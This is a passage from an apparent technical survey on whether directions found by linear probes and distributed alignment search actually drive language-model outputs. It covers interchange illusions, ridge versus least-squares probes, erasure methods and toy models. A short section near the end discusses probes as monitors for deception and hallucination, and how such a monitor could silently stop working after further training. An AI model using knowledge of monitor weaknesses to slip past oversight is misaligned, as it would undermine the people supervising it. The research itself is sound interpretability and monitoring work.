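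A direction can be sufficient to control an output without being necessary for it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found an extreme case in a toy network that stores some pairs of features as opposite vectors. For five such pairs, a sparse autoencoder had a dictionary vector that lay along a feature's line but was never active when the feature was present. Removing its contribution therefore had exactly zero effect, but adding the vector with the correct sign still controlled the feature's output.

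### The dormant pathway

A successful interchange can also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with two perpendicular directions of length one:

- u varies with the task, but no later layer reads it.
- w is constant on real data, but later layers would respond if it changed.

Neither direction carries the task to the output. Now interchange along their combination, v = (u + w)/√2, using two prompts whose hidden states differ by 2 along u and by 0 along w. Their projections onto v differ by 2/√2 = √2, so the edit adds

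√2 · v = √2 · (u + w)/√2 = u + w

to the base's hidden state. The state moves by 1 along u, which has no effect, and by 1 along w, which changes the output. The information comes from u and the effect comes from w. An interchange along u alone would move the state by 2 in a direction that nothing reads, and an interchange along w alone would not move it at all. Patching the whole hidden state would also fail, because the source and the base have the same value along w.

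DAS looks for directions with the largest desired effect, so it can easily find such a combination. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in GPT-2 Small with short sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the text stops just before naming the recipient. The model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Using DAS, they still found a direction for this position inside that MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped the values along each direction between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A value above 100% means the model on average came to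 prefer the wrong name.

| Part interchanged | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

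For the MLP, the unread part is whatever its output weights map to zero. These weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. In the residual stream, every direction can be read by some later component, so the unread part is whatever is not read by the three attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its unread part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

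They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to this problem, because every earlier update to a position must pass through it. If they are right, most task directions should be less prone to it too, since most researchers extract them from the residual stream.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, accept that the effect occurs but reject the word "illusion". They argue that real inputs usually cause some variation in directions that later layers don't use, so even a faithful direction will normally have an unused component.

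Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output gets x from the third coordinate, so copying that coordinate from a prompt with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But if we first remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains, and an interchange along it gives only 1.8. The test therefore rejects the one direction that Makelov and colleagues consider clearly genuine.

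That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length one, as the interchange formula requires, the output is 5 again. But rescaling also restores the full effect for the dormant combination of the first two coordinates. The network's single output depends on only one direction, and the part of each vector that affects the output lies along it, so the test cannot separate them in this example. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream.

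Wu and colleagues also challenge the experiments. GPT-2 gets over 90% of the sentences right, so they read a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing 47% of the preference is a lot for one component, since several components normally contribute to it. In a second set of experiments, they changed the facts the model gave, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, using directions that were each trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will overfit and may do no more than return the source's answer. This is a strong objection to those experiments, but it doesn't apply to the ones on sentences about names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and templates.

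The two groups agree more than you would expect from their papers' titles. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, interchanges flipped the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. Whatever we call the MLP result, comparing it with a patch of the whole activation takes little compute and would have prevented a wrong conclusion about where GPT-2 stores the position.

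### Redundant copies and unnatural states

Removing a direction may not change the model's output even when the model uses that direction. Suppose that two coordinates, a₁ and a₂, both equal 1 for one task and −1 for another, and that later layers pick the task from the sign of a₁ + a₂. Setting either coordinate to zero leaves the sign unchanged, so each seems unnecessary when tested alone. Setting both to zero makes the sum zero for both tasks, and the later layers can no longer tell the tasks apart.

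A transformer may hold a second copy of the task information at another position. If we remove this information from the last token at layer 12, attention heads in layer 13 may be able to copy it again from the examples. Models can also contain backup components that become active only when another component stops working, as Makelov and colleagues note. So if removing a direction changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Removing the direction at several layers and positions makes the test stronger, but it also disturbs the model more.

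Every intervention except patching a whole hidden state can produce a state that no prompt would. In the toy network, natural hidden states have the form (x, 0, x). The dormant interchange creates (3, 2, 1) and the interchange along the genuine third coordinate creates (1, 0, 5), neither of which occurs naturally. An unnatural state alone is therefore not enough to dismiss a result, and it is more useful to check whether the effect depends on a value that later layers never normally receive. In GPT-2, the MLP's output normally distinguished the two name orders only weakly, but after the interchange it distinguished them strongly and in the opposite direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with a separate subspace for activity that doesn't affect behavior. In these terms, the dormant pathway arises when a learned direction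 includes part of that subspace.

### Erasure methods

Researchers tested probes by removing directions before task vectors became popular. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, which fits a linear classifier, removes its weight direction from the hidden states, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues then used it for "amnesic probing", which erases a property such as part of speech and measures how much worse the model predicts words. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much erasing the property hurt the model's predictions.

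The method can remove more than necessary. In the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues, a₁ = z + n, a₂ = n, and the variances of z and n are 1 and 4. The best readout is a₁ − a₂. Removing that direction leaves only a₁ + a₂ = z + 2n, which still predicts z with an R² of 1/17, or about 0.06. A second round removes this direction too, leaving nothing of the hidden state. Removing the encoding direction (1, 0) instead deletes z in one step and keeps n.

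LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repeated fitting with a single formula. It changes the hidden states as little as possible, measured by average squared change, so that no linear probe can predict the task better than a constant guess. This requires every task to have the same mean hidden state. Removing the task subspace also makes the means equal, because it deletes every task vector, but it may change the hidden states more than necessary. Both methods guarantee erasure only against linear probes. An MLP could still distinguish two tasks with the same mean but different spreads.

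### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state which of three kinds of causal question their evidence answers. Using a model's refusals as the example, they distinguish:

- Association: do certain activations predict refusal?
- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, would a different activation have led the model to refuse?

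A probe can show that information is decodable from a model's activations, but not that the model uses the direction the probe finds. Steering and patching can show whether the model uses it for the prompts and edits tested, but they don't show that the direction is the only mechanism or that the model needs it. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of words like "encodes" or "mediates".

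They place necessity under the third question and say that it requires a model of what stays fixed when something changes. This seems a little too pessimistic for neural networks. A researcher can rerun a prompt with one hidden state changed and everything before it identical, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The researcher can therefore observe the effect of a given edit on a given prompt. It is still unclear which edit counts as removing the task. In the two-dimensional picture, setting the component to zero makes an antonym prompt look like a translation prompt, while setting it to the mean leaves it halfway between the two, and the model may respond differently to each.

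## Does a high R² show that the model uses the direction?

A high R² does not show that the model uses the direction, because a linear probe can predict a property almost perfectly along a direction that has no effect on the model's output. The clearest evidence comes from Emneby and colleagues, who fitted several probes to the same hidden states, varying only the ridge penalty, and then intervened along each probe's direction to test its effect. In both models they studied, ordinary least squares (OLS) gave the highest R², but intervening along its direction had almost no effect. Experiments on brackets, counting and truthfulness showed similar mismatches between R² and effect, although in some of them the model did use the property in another way.

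### A toy model with known beliefs

To check whether an intervention worked, a researcher has to know what the output should have become. Researchers can calculate this exactly for a small transformer that Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained it on sequences of the tokens A, B and C generated by a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three unobserved modes, each with a different most likely token. With the settings that Emneby and colleagues used, a mode produces its most likely token 85% of the time, and the process stays in the same mode from one token to the next 90% of the time.

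An observer who knows these rules can work out how likely each mode is. Before the first token, each mode has probability 1/3. After an A, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next token is a B, they become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The three probabilities at each step are the belief state, and they contain everything from the past that helps predict later tokens. They add up to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal pattern.

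Shai and colleagues fitted an OLS regression from the 64-entry hidden states to the belief states, and its predictions reproduced the fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states, all the predictions collapsed to the center of the triangle. Shai and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the model uses these representations to update its beliefs.

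Emneby and colleagues added an intervention. They listed all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens, calculated the belief state for each, and fitted probes with different ridge penalties. For each of 496 target beliefs, they made the smallest change to the hidden state that moved the probe's prediction to the target. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with those that the target belief implies.

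### The results in both models

Their other model was Llama-2-7B, which they tested with the birth-year prompts and the swap between two people described earlier. They chose birth years because Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already found directions that control a model's answers about them. In the larger Llama-2-13B, a regression on seven components predicted the model's answer with an R² of 0.91. Moving the hidden state along one of these components changed the answer for Karl Popper from 1902 to years between 1880 and 2012. So if a probe's direction has no effect on the birth year the model gives, the probe probably found the wrong direction.

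The table compares the OLS probe, the ridge probe with the lowest intervention error, and the direction from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directly on intervention outcomes. All errors are mean squared errors.

| Model | Direction | Probe error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
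| Toy | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The birth-year variable has variance 1, so the R² values for Llama are 0.93, 0.75 and 0.31. Among these three directions, a higher R² goes with a smaller effect. Without any swap, the intervention error is 13.7. Even the DAS direction leaves a typical error of about two and a half decades, so none of these single directions fully controls the answer.

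The contrast is sharper in the toy model. After a single token, each belief probability already has a variance of about 0.13, so the prediction errors correspond to an R² above 0.999 for OLS and at least 0.97 for ridge. Ridge has a slightly lower R² than OLS, but its intervention error is about a hundred times lower.

The angles suggest that the ridge probe found much the same direction as DAS, although it was fitted only to predict birth years. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within 3 degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 26 degrees would almost never occur by chance.

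### Why least squares favors quiet directions

The explanation is easiest to see along the principal components of the hidden states. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so the regression can choose each weight separately. For a component with a given variance and a given covariance with the target, the weight is

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of prompts and λ is the ridge penalty. OLS is the case λ = 0. A component that varies very little has a tiny denominator, so even a tiny covariance can give it a large weight.

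In a finite sample, every component has some covariance with the target by chance. The typical size of this chance covariance is the standard deviation along the component times the standard deviation of the target, divided by √n. OLS divides the covariance by the component's variance, so the typical weight on an unrelated component grows without limit as that variance approaches zero. The next table applies the values from the Llama experiment, n = 8,000 and λ = 10,000 (so λ/n is 1.25), to two invented components.

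| Component | Variance | Covariance with birth year | OLS weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to birth year | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated and quiet | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

OLS puts more than four times as much weight on the unrelated component as on the related one. With the ridge penalty, the related component gets about 2,000 times as much weight as the unrelated one. One low-variance component barely changes the predictions, but a hidden state in Llama-2-7B has thousands of components, and the low-variance ones together can dominate the direction of w and raise the R² on the data used for the fit. A swap along w then changes the hidden state very little, and mostly in directions that don't affect the output.

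The measurements on Llama fit this account. Of the 4,096 components, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Emneby and colleagues also checked whether components that have no effect alone might have one together. They ran DAS on the 100 components with the largest OLS weights, which hold about 35% of the probe's squared weight, and found no direction that changed the predicted decade.

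Ridge regression does not always favor the directions with the most variance. In Llama, the largest principal component has a variance of 25,570, but the best ridge direction puts little weight on it and has a variance of only 3.8. As the penalty λ grows, each component's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the target, so a high-variance component unrelated to the target gets no weight. In this limit, the ridge direction is the OLS probe's activation pattern. In both models, the intervention error was lowest at an intermediate penalty and rose at larger ones.

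### Does held-out data expose the problem?

When Emneby and colleagues fitted the Llama probes on 80% of the prompts, the OLS probe's error rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. A researcher who compared R² on the held-out prompts would have preferred the ridge probe (about 0.72, against 0.62 for OLS).

More data might reverse that preference. The adjusted R² of 0.86 calculated earlier suggests that with enough prompts, the OLS probe's error would approach 0.14, well below the ridge probe's 0.28. Emneby and colleagues did not test whether the OLS probe's direction would then have more effect on the output.

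In the toy model, the OLS probe had a lower held-out error than the ridge probe (0.0004 versus 0.0049), but its direction still had no effect on the output. The main toy results use every possible sequence, so they contain no sampling noise. Some quiet directions covary with the beliefs, and OLS uses them although the output doesn't depend on them. A poor held-out R² can therefore show that a probe has overfitted, but a good one doesn't show that the probe's direction affects the output.

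### How far the result reaches

The toy model exaggerates the effect because a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. A variance this small looks like rounding error, and it probably comes from layer normalization, which rescales the hidden state before the final scoring and whose output the probes used. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) explains that layer normalization first subtracts the mean of all the entries from each entry, which removes all variation along one direction regardless of what the model has learned. An OLS fit can give such a direction an enormous weight for numerical reasons alone.

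That component is only part of the explanation. The seven components with the most OLS weight hold over 99.9% of the total, and a DAS search found no effective direction in any combination of them. Since each component's weight is independent of the others, deleting the flat component would still leave about 99% of the remaining squared weight on components that have no effect.

A more practical limitation is that Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by measuring intervention error for about a dozen candidates, so R² alone did not lead them to the effective direction. Choosing among a dozen probes can't explain an angle of 26 degrees, since each was fitted only to predict birth years. But the result doesn't show that a penalty chosen in the usual way, by held-out R², would work as well. They also tested only one language model, and their theory covers numerical properties, while most probes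 are classifiers.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide some evidence for classifiers. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using the family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

which is the earlier LDA formula with a ridge term added (I is the identity matrix). A small λ keeps the direction close to LDA, and a large one gives the difference of means. They used each direction both to classify texts and to steer the model. To compare directions fairly, they chose steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

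In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for classification was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for steering matched those used for the probe. These results support the claim that the best direction for prediction is rarely the best for changing the output, but they give less reason to expect that one penalty will work everywhere.

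### An inert direction doesn't mean unused information

It would be a mistake to conclude from the OLS result that Llama ignores birth years. Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates,

a₁ = 3z + n
a₂ = 0.01z

where z is the birth year, n is an unrelated disturbance, and both have variance 1. Later layers respond to a₁ and ignore a₂. OLS predicts z perfectly as 100 times a₂, so its R² is 1. Swapping a₂ between two people changes nothing, but the model does use the birth year, through a₁.

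A ridge penalty with λ/n = 1.25 changes the weights to about 0.27 on a₁ and 0.002 on a₂. R² falls to 0.89, and the probe now points almost exactly along the coordinate the model uses. A failed intervention along a probe's direction is therefore evidence about that direction. Finding out whether the model uses the property at all requires testing other directions, such as the activation pattern, or changing the whole hidden state.

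### Brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) raises the same question about two-layer transformers trained on balanced sequences such as ([{}]), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to match the type of the last bracket that is still open.

A probe for nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and an R² of 0.44. In harder versions of the task, R² was between 0.71 and 0.89. Removing the depth direction did not lower accuracy on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open. Accuracy instead depended on a single attention link from the closing position back to the matching opening bracket. Blocking this link lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

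The claim that the link matters is well supported, but the evidence that the model doesn't use depth is weaker. Accuracy here measures only whether the model closes with the right type of bracket, which doesn't require depth. Depth matters for other predictions in the training data, because a sequence at maximum depth has to close a bracket next and only a sequence at depth zero can end. A model that used depth for those predictions could score just as well on this test after losing the depth information.

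The probe may also have found a quiet direction. It used a ridge penalty of 1 on what must have been tens of thousands of token positions, so it was almost an OLS probe. The subspace that Sharma and colleagues found for distance (the number of steps between two brackets in the nesting tree) also looks unusually quiet. Removing eight of its directions reduced accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions.

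Sharma and colleagues add a qualification based on queries and keys, the two vectors that attention heads compute from the hidden states and use to compare positions. When they removed the probe's directions from only the queries and keys, attention to the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from a starting value close to 1. They conclude that attention probably does use this geometry. But they report no control with random directions for this test, and the edits removed between 8 and 32 dimensions, so general damage might explain part of the drop.

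The two results could be compatible if the researchers removed the directions from the final layer's hidden states, which the probes also used. The attention heads would already have run by then, so the removal could have affected only the final scoring step.

### Counting

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show more directly how the effect of information depends on the layer. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 shapes in artificial images, and it reached 100% accuracy. The network has one hidden state for each patch of the image and one for an extra position, the CLS token, which it uses to produce its answer.

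| Hidden state | Layers | Accuracy of a probe for the count | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch containing a shape | Middle | Low but rising | Changes the answer |
| Patch containing a shape | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token | Middle | About 90% | None |
| CLS token | Final | High | Changes the answer |

In one test of the middle layers, the hidden state of a patch with a shape was copied from an image with two shapes into an image with one. The same shape was already at that position, but the answer still changed from 1 to 2. Patches in the final layers contain a much more accurate count, but replacing one has no effect on the answer. In the very last layer, it can't have an effect, because no attention step remains to carry information from the patches to the CLS token.

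Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still adding new information to the CLS token, so a replaced value may not last. If so, the count there is an early version of something the model uses later. They tested one model on 20 pairs of images and present this explanation as preliminary. For task directions too, the same information can matter at one layer or position and not at another, so a probe and an intervention are comparable only if they use the same layer and position.

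### Truth directions and sparse autoencoders

A probe's direction can also matter to the model even when most of the direction's largest parts do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively and removed the direction at layer 20. This switched the model's answer between "True" and "False" for 18.1% of statements, so the model depends on the direction to some extent.

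They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into 16,384 features, and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used how closely a feature's vector aligns with the probe. The other used the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings, though chance alone would give just 0.02. Removing features had these effects:

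| Features removed | Number | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| In both top groups | 16 | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 16 | 6.1% |
| Contribute most to the probe's output on real data | 16 | 17.6% |
| Random | 16 | 0.8% |

Removing 54 features that were in both top groups raised the share of changed answers to 27%. The size of the edit can't explain the difference between the groups, because removing the features most aligned with the probe took away more of the hidden state's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the features in both groups) but changed fewer answers.

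The most effective group of features was the one Tiwari and colleagues chose using the probe, based on both how well each feature aligns with the probe and how active it is. Removing a feature that aligns closely with w but is hardly ever active does little. This resembles the OLS problem, where large weights fall on directions with little activity.

Removing the shared features biased the model toward answering "False". In a sample of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 in the opposite direction. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the edit did not make the model more honest. The advantage of the shared features was also smaller when the researchers chose them on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The figures were then 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for features ranked highly only by the probe.

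They also fitted logistic-regression probes with different penalties. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the features with the largest weights changed almost completely. The top 30 features of the probe with the strongest penalty and those of the probe without a penalty had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 means identical sets. Very different directions can therefore have nearly the same score, so we can't tell from the score alone which of them the model uses.

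Directions that work for individual prompts may also fail when averaged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found that probes could identify "recovering" hidden states on held-out questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. Rotating the hidden state toward a direction made from a question's own states raised accuracy from 46% to 85%, but rotating it toward the average of these directions over a task left accuracy at 46%. The probes detected something the questions share, but the shared direction was not enough to produce correct answers.

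### Why would a model encode what it doesn't use?

Some information is present in the activations because even untrained layers pass on much of their input. Training can also create features that don't help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces these features to two effects.

Pre-caching arises because attention heads at later positions can use a hidden state, so training rewards a feature at one position if it improves a later prediction. Circuit sharing arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions also runs at positions where it has no use.

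They tested this on sequences whose first half is random and whose second half consists of whichever tokens were most frequent in the first. During the first half, transformers encoded the most frequent token even though tracking it doesn't help to predict the next one. The probes did worst when the researchers blocked both effects during training, by stopping later errors from changing earlier hidden states and by using separate weights for the two halves.

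The board game Othello provides a less artificial case. A model that predicts legal moves doesn't need to know the state of every square, because some squares have no influence on which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues retrained such a model and estimated how much each part of the training signal contributed to its representation of the board. These are 95% confidence intervals for the contributions, in arbitrary units:

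| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

For the irrelevant squares, the next move's contribution is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two contributions are positive. Probes could still recover these squares better than chance, though less well than the relevant ones.

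Shai and colleagues give a similar reason why a model should keep its full belief state. Two belief states can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, so a model that merged them would predict the later tokens less accurately. They tested this with a process that produces two random bits followed by a third bit that depends on both. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The regression needed the hidden states from all layers, because no single layer contained the full pattern.

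"Unused" may therefore mean only that the next prediction doesn't depend on the information. If we measure an intervention's effect only on the next token, we would miss a feature that matters ten tokens later. Rofin and colleagues removed features in Gemma 2 2B at one position and compared the total change in all later predictions with the change in the next one. Features with a very high or very low ratio between these two changes were more often related to code and other formal text.

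Whether a model uses a direction may also depend on the stage of training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models of six sizes through eight checkpoints and found that representations became readable before they had a causal effect. A direction with no causal effect at one checkpoint might therefore gain one later in training.

### When a reliable readout is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the direction. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain recordings. A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know where a function originates, but someone building a brain-computer interface mainly needs accurate predictions. A monitor that warns when a language model is likely to be wrong or deceptive also mainly needs accurate predictions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can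 do this with a fraction of the compute needed to run a second model.

Such a monitor can be useful even if steering along its direction can't fix the problem. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact, but steering along the probes' directions corrected 0% of them. The paper recommends using a probe's warning to trigger another step, such as declining to answer or looking up the facts. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions, the refusal rate rose by 18–44 percentage points where the models' wrong answers varied between attempts, but only by 2–5 points where they kept giving the same wrong answer.

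For monitoring, held-out R² is more relevant than an intervention, so OLS gives the better probe for the toy model's beliefs even though its direction is inert. But the held-out data has to resemble the prompts the monitor will run on. The bracket-depth probe's R², for example, fell from 0.44 to −1.00 on more deeply nested sequences.

Further training could also change or erase the signal along an inert direction without affecting the model's performance, because the output doesn't depend on it. The monitor would then stop working with no visible change in the model's behavior. A direction that the model needs is probably safer in this respect, although the model could still learn to do the same job in another way.

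A probe can also be accurate because it detects something other than its intended target. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B reasoning problems with several possible answers. Their probe for the final answer was right 86% of the time one token before the model's conclusion first named it, but only 18% of the time sixteen tokens earlier, which is about chance. This suggests that the probe detected the next word rather than a decision. To check, they took positions just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate and fitted separate probes for the next candidate and the final answer. Accuracy was 96.6% for the next candidate (chance was 23.4%) and 22.1% for the final answer (chance was 18.6%).

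The pattern doesn't always hold. In Qwen3-8B, with different questions and a different kind of probe, Han and colleagues could predict the final answer much better than they could predict the next candidate. A developer who wants to monitor a model's decisions would have to run this comparison on that model and the prompts it will be given, because a high score for the final answer could come from either signal.

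## Does a low R² show that the task is not encoded?

A low R² shows only that one kind of formula, applied to one set of hidden states, predicts one label badly. If a model performs a task correctly, at least one hidden state at every layer must depend on the task, because the model computes its output from each layer's hidden states in turn. In the first layers, the hidden states may encode only the examples themselves, and not yet what they have in common. A low R² therefore usually leaves open whether the task is missing from the particular place that was probed or the R² is low for some other reason.

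### Directions with little variance

Encoding R² and projection R² are low whenever the task moves the hidden state only a little compared with everything else. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how small this movement can be for directions that separate true from false statements. For each of nine kinds of statement, they trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden state at the final full stop. At layer 25 of 32, the share of the variance along the probe's direction ranged from 0.5% to 29.3%, with a mean of 7.5%.

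| Kind of statement | Share of variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | about 1.0 |
| One fact, such as "The city of Paris is in France" | 17.0% | about 1.0 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3% | about 1.0 |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% | 0.82 |

Harder statements tend to have smaller shares, but the share doesn't predict accuracy well. The shares for joined facts and for counts over two cities differ by a factor of nine, yet the probes classify both almost perfectly. The probe for single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" also does well with a share of 1.0%, slightly less than the share for counts over five cities. Even the lowest share, 0.5%, is about 20 times what a uniformly random direction would capture.

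If R² is low but the held-out decoding R² or AUROC is high, the task can be read from the hidden state but makes up only a small part of it.

A strong ridge penalty can also lower decoding R² for a low-variance direction, as it did for the untrained image network. If one coordinate equals 0.1z, where the task variable z has variance 1, ordinary least squares reaches an R² of 1. The penalty from the birth-year experiment (λ/n = 1.25) lowers R² to 0.016, while λ/n = 0.001 leaves it at 0.99. Trying a range of penalties would show whether the penalty is causing the low R².

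Training on too few prompts also lowers held-out R², as the random-label example showed. Suppose the best possible linear probe in that example had an R² of 0.5 instead of 0. A least-squares probe fitted on 5,000 prompts would then score about −1.8 on new prompts, and one fitted on 40,000 would score about 0.44. If R² is still rising as the training set grows, a low value reflects the amount of data more than the model.

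### Othello and the choice of label

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board, then probed its hidden states for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and non-linear ones did well, so for several months the model seemed to encode the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same model and introduced the relabeling described earlier, from black and white to "mine" and "yours".

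| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common state of each square at that move) | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of the others would also score about 75%, since roughly half the squares are empty on an average move. So the linear probe may have learned almost nothing about color.

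Multiplication explains why. Write color as +1 for black and −1 for white, and turn as +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A stone belongs to the player about to move if color × turn is +1, so

color = ownership × turn

where ownership is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the four combinations of ownership and turn are equally common, color has zero correlation with each of them. A linear probe that can see both ownership and turn therefore has an R² of 0 for color, while a non-linear probe can multiply the two and get it exactly right. Both factors do seem to be available. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained a similar model, and a linear probe for whose turn it was reached over 99% accuracy.

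If R² is low over all prompts but high within each group defined by a second variable, the model has probably combined the label with that variable. For instance, if black is about to move in every example, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear probe for color should work. According to Baldwin, Nanda first demonstrated the linear probes in much this way, by training them only on alternating moves.

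To test whether the model uses the new label or the label is just convenient for the probe, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the hidden states in 1,000 test positions to change the owner of a square. The edit reduced the average number of errors in the model's predicted moves, relative to the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10. This was slightly fewer than with the earlier and more complicated non-linear edit (0.12).

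### Sign and magnitude

Two properties can also share a single axis. A 2026 interpretability puzzle used a small network that detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or a country. In one 64-entry hidden layer, linear probes recovered seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. The linear probe for country mentions had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, but a small non-linear probe reached 0.99.

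The network had put countries on the same axis as food. Texts that mention food lie on the positive side and other texts on the negative side. Texts that mention a country lie near zero, whichever side they are on. A simplified version has four equally common cases:

| Position on the axis | Mentions food | Mentions a country |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no |

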